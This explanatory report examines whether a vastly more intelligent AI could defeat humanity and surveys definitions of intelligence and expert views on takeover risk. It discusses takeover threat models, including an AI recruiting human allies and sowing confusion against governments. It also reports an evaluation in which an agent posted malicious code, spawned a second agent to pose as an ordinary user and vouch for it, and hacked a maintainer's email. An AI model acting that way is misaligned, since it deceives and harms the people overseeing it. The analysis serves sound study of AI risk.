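# Could a vastly more intelligent system outmanoeuvre humanity, and does "intelligence" imply that it could?

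## The claim that a superintelligence would win, and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. Many people who warn of catastrophe from AI believe that if such a system's aims conflicted with humanity's, no laws, armies or security procedures would stop it from getting its way. They call this outcome an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against humanity's will, whether or not humanity survives.

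Whether they are right depends on how much a system could achieve through intelligence against humanity, which would start with nearly everything else, including money, territory, power stations and guns.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". The mathematician Alan Turing made it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. Turing thought that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he concluded, "therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". In this passage Turing gives reasons why machines would become cleverer than people, but he doesn't explain why the cleverer party would end up in charge.

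In 1965 Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, not only through a single program rewriting its own code, provided that each round of improvements adds to the capacity for the next. But Good compared the machine only with individuals. A machine that beats every individual at every mental task would not necessarily beat a government, or the world's scientists working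 together, and a lot of confusion comes from conflating these comparisons.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. The definition at the top of this section comes from Bostrom's basic definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The book also examined how such a system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination.

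Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the claim most starkly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same case more briefly in *The Problem* (2024), which calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods.

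### Four premises

Stripped down, the argument goes like this:

1. People can build systems vastly more intelligent than people.
2. Greater intelligence brings greater ability to win conflicts.
3. The advantage would be large enough to overcome humanity's resources, institutions and controls.
4. The system's aims would conflict with ours.

If all four premises hold, humanity loses. The rest of this report examines premises 2 and 3. It assumes premises 1 and 4, which have large literatures of their own, for the sake of argument.

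Premise 1 is easier to accept than it once was. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that many people now expect AI of about that level within a decade. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stall once AI reaches the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

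Premise 4 relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, put the idea plainly in Toronto in November 2026: "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things" (quoted in Field 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). The thesis shows only that conflicting aims are possible, so arguing that they are likely requires a further argument about how developers train these systems.

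Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. Premise 2 is that the more intelligent side does better, other things being equal. Premise 3 is about how large that advantage is when other things are far from equal. A clever prisoner is more likely to escape than a dull one, but plenty of very clever prisoners serve out their sentences, because walls and guard rotas work even when nobody on the staff is a genius. Power, the ability to bring about outcomes against opposition, can come from intelligence, but it can also come from resources such as money, machines, territory, legal authority, allies, information and time. Humanity would presumably hold most of these when a conflict began. So a person can fully accept premise 2 and still think premise 3 is false.

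One reply is that humanity would not fight as a single side. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in this year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He said a system working against a government or an AI company could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If the government then took dramatic steps to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or the tech companies were abusing AI. If this is right, many of the resources counted as humanity's could end up serving the system. How many it could actually take is an empirical question.

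### Three disputes in one

People who argue about premises 2 and 3 are often having several arguments at once.

People dispute what "intelligent" means. If it just means "good at getting what one wants in all sorts of situations", then a vastly more intelligent system wins more or less by definition. MIRI comes close to this by defining superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". This makes it easy to conclude that a superintelligence would win, but it makes premise 1 much harder to establish, because someone must show that people could build a system that meets the definition.

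There is also an empirical dispute about whether a system that is superb at reasoning, learning and abstraction would defeat humanity, if we don't assume in advance what those abilities can achieve. Games, wars, the history of science and experiments with existing AI all provide evidence, some more directly than others.

People also disagree about whether anyone can judge the matter before such a system exists. Some critics consider the scenario too speculative to have a probability. Pessimists have a version of this worry too. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but the title of his essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, suggests that the figure probably can't be checked in time.

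### AI in December 2026, and who believes what

No publicly known system is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but the gap has narrowed quickly. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, credits today's frontier systems with abilities in programming, mathematics, research, tool use and coherent work over extended periods. Conitzer judges that together these make Good's old loop of machines designing better machines look plausible, and AI companies are starting to pursue it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems recently produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. In 2025 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 leading researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligence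 may arrive as soon as next year. But proving theorems is very different from beating people who are trying to stop you, and the evidence for the second ability is thinner and odder. Field recounts an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When human maintainers stood in its way, it created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. It also hacked the email of the person who maintained the code. Field does not report whether the ruse worked.

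*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will keep control of it and be able to neutralise every rival's defences easily. The "extinction" camp thinks that nobody will keep control of it, and that humanity will die out or permanently lose power. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without giving any person or machine the means to overpower everyone else. Although public debate obscures this, the hawks who want to win an AI race and the campaigners who want to stop it agree that superintelligence would beat any opposition that lacked it. They disagree about whether its builders could keep control of it. Outright doubt about premise 3 is found mostly in the replacement camp, where it is mixed with a separate expectation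 that progress will be slow. Some security scholars also doubt premise 3, on narrower grounds. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence that tried to disarm a nuclear power.

Christiano is now among the most prominent pessimists. He helped to invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. In Toronto he called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant by a takeover that AI systems pursue goals and are in charge on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them, including the US president, would have as much success as a private individual trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the odds at "something like a coin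 flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. A week later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at roughly 10%, and gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence in that time unless the industry slows. He cited the recent run of mathematical results as one of his reasons.

Estimates like these combine all four premises, so they cannot serve as evidence for premise 3. Read roughly, Christiano's two figures for the coming year suggest he thinks a superintelligence that appeared within the year would more likely than not fail to take over within that year. The reason could be decent aims, good safeguards or too little time, and we can't tell which from the figures.

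Hinton's remarks in Toronto came closer to arguing directly from greater intelligence to victory. He warned that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and, in Field's account, compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old child supervising "an extremely tough adult". The comparison is imperfect because the adult is also stronger and controls more resources than the child, whereas premise 3 concerns a contest in which the less intelligent side has those advantages.

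### How often people make the argument

People offer surprisingly little explicit defence of the step from intelligence to victory, given how important the claim is. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides a rough count of the arguments about AI risk made in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show on which many AI researchers have appeared, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's opinions about AI risk into conclusions and the chains of premises behind them, and a third merged their output. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains they checked. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic.

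The argument that Koçak and colleagues label "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable" appears in six chains, from four speakers. It starts with AI surpassing human-level intelligence. The next premise is that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and the conclusion is that humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest it. The argument that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans is far more common, appearing in 14 chains from 12 speakers. It also ends with the AI overriding or displacing humanity, but most of the reasoning supports premise 4, and almost no support is given for the final step, that the AI would win.

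Most of the optimists' objections also target premises other than premise 3. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is an objection to premise 1. Five said that AI lacks the evolved drives that make humans seek dominance, which is an objection to premise 4. The objections to premise 3 varied. Four speakers trusted human oversight and off-switches, two expected rival AIs to keep one another in check, and one pointed out that an AI dependent on human infrastructure would not survive wrecking civilisation. Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer and well-known sceptic, argued that people would have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI attacking them, and that these assistants would block its attempts at persuasion much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

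These numbers are small, and they come from guests whom one host chose to invite. The grouping is also somewhat uncertain, since on existential risk the two models both supported only about three-quarters of the final categories. Little can therefore be concluded from the difference between six chains and nine. It is harder to explain as noise the broad pattern that goals and timelines get most of the attention and the contest itself gets little.

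Koçak and colleagues also paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and looked for where they first diverged. About 40% of these root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, and only about 4% definitions. The figure for definitions may be too low, because speakers across the whole corpus left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, against 9% of their factual ones. The models tried to fill the gaps, but an unspoken definition is hard to reconstruct from a transcript. Guests can argue about whether a superintelligence would outsmart humanity without saying what they mean by intelligence, so the dispute may still be partly about that word.

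## What "intelligence" means

People use the word "intelligence" for different purposes. A school psychologist wants to compare children, while an engineer wants to know whether this year's program is better than last year's. A definition that works well for one purpose can give silly answers when used for the other. Most arguments about superintelligence rely on one of four accounts of intelligence, usually without saying so, and these accounts give conflicting answers even about familiar things like calculators and corporations.

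### Achieving goals

The best-known formal definition of intelligence in AI comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007): an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a definition that would fit any machine, however unlike a person, and arrived at this one after comparing definitions from psychologists and computer scientists.

They then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. In chess, the observation would be the board and the reward might come only with a win. The agent's one fixed goal is to collect reward, but environments can give rewards for almost anything, so the set-up can represent almost any goal. The agent's intelligence is then

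$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
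- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to earn in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

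The environments are weighted because $E$ is infinite, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10. An answer of 58 would be marked wrong, even though there is a polynomial that fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

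A toy version with only three environments shows how the sum behaves.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A scores 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.70, and B scores 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.1125, or about 0.56. A therefore counts as more intelligent, but B does far better in the third environment. If that environment is the contest for control, B wins despite its lower score.

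Legg and Hutter discuss a real case of this. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on their measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude program that records which actions were rewarded after which observations would always lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it scores higher because it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

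The ranking also depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. If a different machine gave the third environment a K of 1 and the first a K of 3, A would score about 0.44 and B about 0.68. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can reorder agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents but had no elegant way to remove it.

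Even in a single environment, the score depends on how good an agent's bets are rather than on how they turn out. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but in that round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

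### The highest possible score

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the maximum score, and named it AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment $\mu$ as one it might be in, and weights each by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so that simpler environments are more probable. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. At each turn it considers all the ways the interaction could go and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

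Nobody can build AIXI. Finding an environment's K means finding the shortest program that describes it, which requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs keep running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which of them will ever stop. Even with every value of K, the look-ahead would take impractically long. Programmers can only approximate AIXI. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical test based on the score. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that some algorithms get closer to AIXI as they get more computing power. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal improvement.

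AIXI is also the best only on average. According to Genewein and colleagues, other agents can earn more in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward across all of them when simpler environments count for more. In the example of the man with the banknotes, AIXI would very probably say yes to the thirteenth note after twelve free ones, and a gadget wired to say no in round thirteen would outlive it. But the gadget would do badly in nearly every other environment, so its average reward would be very low. The guarantee also covers only computable environments. AIXI itself isn't computable, so the original theory doesn't cover a world containing a second AIXI. A 2025 extension of the theory is an attempt to fix this.

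The averaging has critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a related complaint, that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to measure if one cares about this world. The complaint is strong here because an argument about AI takeover concerns only a handful of environments, and the formula weights them by program length, regardless of how important they are.

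Legg and Hutter wrote *From AGI to ASI* with 12 others, but the paper uses the score only as loose grounding. It defines superintelligence by returning to comparisons with people, this time with a large organisation. A superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This standard is far more demanding than I. J. Good's, which requires a machine to outdo any individual.

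### The general factor in test scores

In the early twentieth century, the psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first intelligence test to tell children with mental disabilities from children with behaviour problems. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) recounts how Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one test tended to do well on other, seemingly unrelated tests. Spearman attributed this to a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

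In the simplest model, a person's standardised score on test $j$ is $\lambda_j g + e_j$, where $g$ is the person's level of the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_j$ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If one test has a $\lambda$ of 0.8 and another 0.7, the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between them. Factor analysis is the statistical procedure for finding the $\lambda$ values that best reproduce all the correlations at once.

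A good fit doesn't prove that $g$ refers to a single thing in the head. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects the standard objections. Factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain the pattern, but so would many other causal arrangements. The psychologist Edwin Boring also pointed out a circularity in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Treating $g$ only as shorthand for the correlations avoids both objections, but then it no longer explains why anybody does well.

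Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests for machines, compares $g$ to physical fitness. If a large group of people ran a marathon, swam and threw basketballs, their results would correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness. That factor would be real enough to be useful to a coach, but it would not mean that a very fit person could handle every physical task, such as surviving on Venus.

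It is hard to apply $g$ to machines because it describes how members of a population differ from one another. A single machine, like a single person, has no $g$ of its own. IQ scores place people relative to other people, so "an IQ of 1,000" has no clear meaning, because nobody scores near that level to calibrate it. Giving a machine an IQ test doesn't help much either. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved a type of geometric puzzle found in intelligence tests, but the programmer had worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the method into the code. Today's language models learn instead, and they can beat the human average on IQ-style tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that skill at such puzzles may go with wider abilities in humans, but that this is a fact about one species. Nobody has shown that the same correlations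 hold among machines.

### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet's own definition started from a complaint that AI companies kept announcing progress towards general intelligence when a program beat champions at a game, only for the program to prove useless at anything else. Chollet argued that developers can give a program skill at any known task, without making it generally intelligent, by writing in a lot of knowledge about the task or by supplying unlimited practice. With unlimited practice, even a lookup table will do, provided it has an entry close enough to every situation that might come up. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

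Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure has to allow for what the system knew at the start (its "priors"), how much practice it had (its "experience") and how different the new situations are from those it practised on. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at tasks neither has met before, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled.

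The formal version separates the learner from what it produces. An "intelligent system" studies a task and generates a "skill program", and the evaluation then tests the frozen skill program alone. On this view, the intelligence belongs to the system that produced the program, and the program itself is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

In *On the measure of intelligence*, Chollet says he thinks intelligence always has a scope, and unlike Legg and Hutter, he doesn't try to cover every possible environment. He considers human intelligence itself quite specialised. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He therefore proposes to measure AI on tasks that make sense to people and use only knowledge that humans seem to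 be born with, such as that objects persist and that agents have goals. He says he isn't offering the one true definition. A later dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

Chollet's ARC tests put the idea into practice, and machines have recently caught up on them. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the best entry in this year's contest scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, against 24.03% for last year's winner. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March, puts the system into small interactive games with no stated rules or goal, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 99.9% in September with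 a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning, and 62.7% with the standard one. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, again with a non-standard set-up. Systems can also do well without a giant company's computers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard from an open-source model running offline on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agents tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves, and kept files of what they had confirmed and ruled out.

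On the most direct test of Chollet's idea, then, machines now learn at least as efficiently as a typical person. How much the result shows about their intelligence in his full sense depends on what counts as practice. ARC Prize counts moves inside the game. Chollet's definition also counts a system's earlier training and whatever its developers built in, and for a model trained on a large part of the internet, that total is enormous and hard to calculate. The critic Gary Marcus (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*) called the September result impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

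### No single scale

Calling a system "vastly more intelligent than people" assumes that minds can be ranked on one scale, with people somewhere in the middle. Pluralists about intelligence reject this assumption.

According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, building a scale of intelligence would mean listing every kind of cognitive task, deciding how much each matters, measuring a system on all of them and combining the results. Different but equally plausible weights would give the same system a very different score, and there is no fact about which score is right. People are good at learning languages and bad at holding ten things in mind at once, and a scale they design will tend to favour their strengths.

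Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence is superhuman in some areas but fails in others where few humans would, sometimes within a single subject. Its odd mistakes are weaker evidence against general intelligence than critics suppose. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one kind of task is weak evidence of ability on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is more likely to stay uneven, however powerful it gets, than to outperform people at virtually everything.

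The argument against a single scale applies only when each of two agents does better than the other at something. In the toy example, A and B swap places when the weights change, but an agent that earned 0.95 in all three environments would beat both whatever the weights. Bostrom's superintelligence, far ahead of people at virtually everything, would come close to this. Superintelligence is therefore still meaningful under pluralism, but pluralism gives a reason to doubt that a real system would be so evenly good, and it makes "more intelligent than us" a poor description of any system that isn't.

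*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum from realism to a more radical pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal process, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists at the far end hold that intelligence is many processes with no common measure, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed, so it is a mistake to rank an ant against a human.

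Their main example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has walked and in which directions. This method would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles force detours and landmarks are everywhere. A realist can answer that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, in different ways. The pluralist replies that this "problem" exists only in the researcher's description.

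The realist view seems stronger here, at least when it comes to conflict. If two agents want the same power station, they face the same problem even if their minds have nothing in common. The radical version also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues themselves point out. If any mental strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest it might then be more useful to ask directly about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is.

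### Four test cases

A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic. It would score close to zero on Legg and Hutter's formula, because it can't respond to reward and does nothing useful in almost every environment. It would score zero on Chollet's measure, because it never learns. The general factor doesn't apply to calculators. If a child could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly, people would probably think the child was bright in other ways, but it would be a mistake to infer the same about a calculator. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept that the calculator has a very narrow ability, and they see no sharp line between narrow and general.

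A trained chess engine is narrow on any account, but the procedure that trained it might not be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that the best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car that could do so couldn't play chess. Under Chollet's definition, the trained engine is only a skill program, and if the training procedure can also learn Go or an unfamiliar game from scratch, the intelligence belongs to the procedure. Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction for the Legg–Hutter score. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it is fair to compare it with a whole method of building and training a model, or to compare a trained model with AIXI after AIXI has seen the same training data.

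A corporation seems to fit Legg and Hutter's informal definition well, since it pursues goals in many markets and legal systems and adapts when they change. Chollet observes that companies, markets and science as an institution all fit the usual definitions of intelligence, and that people refuse to call them intelligent only because they aren't human-like enough. But a good part of what a corporation achieves comes from its money and legal rights. Legg and Hutter's formula handles this better than their informal definition, because it puts every agent in the same environment with the same available actions. A firm's money is then part of the environment, and any other agent in the firm's place would have it too, so only the quality of the decisions affects the score. In ordinary speech, people don't separate decisions from resources, and a rich firm with mediocre managers can look cleverer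 than a poor one with good managers. Chollet's own measure has a different problem, because a firm can acquire a skill overnight by hiring someone who has it, and it isn't obvious whether that is learning. As for $g$, a corporation can't take an IQ test, though each of its employees could.

Language models are the case that matters most for current AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, but then got low scores on the two-dimensional puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the test set-up. The score tripled when the company switched on two settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and one that compressed long histories. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game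 in which no leading model had got past the first.

A proponent of $g$ would not have predicted this mixture of success and failure, because people who can settle famous conjectures can generally also finish a simple puzzle game. The Legg–Hutter measure gives simple environments the most weight, so failing in them lowers a model's score more than excelling in complicated ones raises it, though "simple" here means short to describe to a computer, which may not match what people find easy. Chollet would ask how much of the mathematics came from learning something new and how much from the many proofs in the training data. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect this mixture from a strange intelligence, and on their view neither the proof nor the blunder settles how capable the model is elsewhere.

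The two settings pose a problem for all four accounts, because they changed what the model could remember without changing the model itself. If intelligence belongs to the model alone, the model was equally intelligent before and after. If it belongs to the model together with its memory and tools, a configuration change made that whole system much more intelligent in an afternoon. People who worry about AI usually have the whole system in mind, since that is what acts.

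### Achievement and cognitive definitions

Some definitions of intelligence include success and others don't. Intelligence on an achievement definition is the ability to reach one's goals in a wide range of situations. On a cognitive definition, it is a set of mental abilities, such as reasoning, learning and abstraction, regardless of what they achieve. The cognitive definition therefore leaves open whether having more of these abilities would let anyone defeat humanity.

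Legg and Hutter give an achievement definition of intelligence. They quote a statement by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a general mental capability involving reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. They don't dispute the list, but they take intelligence to be the "effect" of such capacities, and say that quite different capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. The 52 experts' definition is cognitive, because it treats the capacities themselves as intelligence, regardless of what they enable anyone to achieve.

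The general factor also belongs on the cognitive side. Researchers extract it from test scores, so any link between high scores and success at school or work is an empirical finding rather than part of the definition. Chollet's definition is mainly cognitive because it gives no credit for success as such. A system that wins through vast practice may have hardly any intelligence in his sense. His definition fits less cleanly, though, because he measures learning by how well the learner ends up performing.

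Some pluralists define intelligence by achievement and others by cognitive abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale but define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals through the use of information, which is an achievement definition without the ranking. Requiring the use of information excludes physical strength alone. The radical pluralism that Oldenburg and colleagues describe also leans towards achievement, since it counts any mental strategy that works in its niche. The psychologist Howard Gardner, whom both papers cite, offers a cognitive form of pluralism that splits human intelligence into several separate abilities.

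## Whether superiority follows from the definition

On an achievement definition, a very short argument seems to show that humanity would lose:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of situations.
2. A superintelligence has far more intelligence than humanity as a whole.
3. So it is far better than humanity at achieving goals in a wide range of situations.
4. A conflict with humanity is one of those situations.
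5. So where its goals conflict with humanity's, it achieves its own.

People rely on this argument but seldom spell it out. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) comes close to stating it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, where he defends the usual case for AI risk. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in the field. It needs only "instrumental" intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. He argues that with enough of it the AI will succeed, because "achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". This reasoning uses no facts about armies, factories or computer security.

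Step 5 can be false even if every earlier step is true. A system can be better across a wide range of situations without being better in all of them, as in the toy example with agents A and B. The conflict with humanity might be one of the exceptions.

"Ability" is also ambiguous. It could mean what an agent can achieve from its actual position. Humanity then has an enormous amount of ability, because it starts with the power stations and the guns, and step 2 is true only of an extraordinary system. Or it could mean what an agent would achieve from the same position as its rival. Step 2 is then much easier to satisfy, but step 5 no longer follows, because the two sides won't start from the same position.

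### How much the word "superintelligence" assumes

Whether step 2 is plausible depends on what counts as a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires cognitive performance far beyond that of "humans", but does not specify how many humans or whether they are working together. Like Good's definition, it therefore leaves open whether the system could beat people who cooperate.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a stricter definition, which compares the system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. The system should also finish in a tenth of that time or less. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the standard. Without this limit, the experts could, in the extreme case, invent a superintelligence and give it the problem, and no system would ever qualify.

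Meeting this standard does not show that a system would win a fight, because the experts and the system work on the same problem separately and neither tries to stop the other. A system that passed would presumably plan a military campaign better than tens of thousands of staff officers, but it would still need something to fight with. Its opponents would also have far more than tens of thousands of people, as well as today's technology, including other AI systems. Genewein and colleagues themselves describe superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

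They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, on which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They reject it, partly because it wrongly suggests that people would have no role left. A system that met this definition also wouldn't necessarily be able to outmanoeuvre humanity, because people who can't improve its performance might still be able to stop it, just as someone who couldn't improve a surgeon's work could still cut the power to the operating theatre.

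Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an entry for the online reference work Arbital last updated in 2016, goes further than Bostrom in a different direction. The entry grades performance in a domain:

- **Optimal:** no improvement is possible.
- **Strongly superhuman:** well ahead of even the best person.
- **Weakly superhuman:** usually ahead of the best person, and always ahead of most people.
- **Par-human:** roughly level with most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses.
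- **Subhuman:** behind most people.

By definition, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, except those like tic-tac-toe where perfect play leaves no room for improvement, in which it must be optimal. Yudkowsky grants that such a system would have limits, but warns against taking much comfort from them. He compares it to a supernova, whose heat is finite but still far more than a flame-retardant suit can withstand.

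Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence should be "efficient" relative to every human and every human group. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains the two kinds of efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but you can't know that its guess will be 10% too low, because any evidence you have for that is also available to it. The idea is modelled on the stock market, where prices are often wrong, but somebody who claims to predict 10% moves in the share prices of the biggest American companies a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken.

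Instrumental efficiency is the same idea applied to plans. Suppose an agent chooses the plan $\pi_0$. Let $U$ measure how well an outcome serves its goals, and let $E[U \mid \pi]$ be the value of $U$ it can expect from following a plan $\pi$. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to humans if no human can find an alternative $\pi_1$ for which

$$E[U \mid \pi_1] > E[U \mid \pi_0]$$

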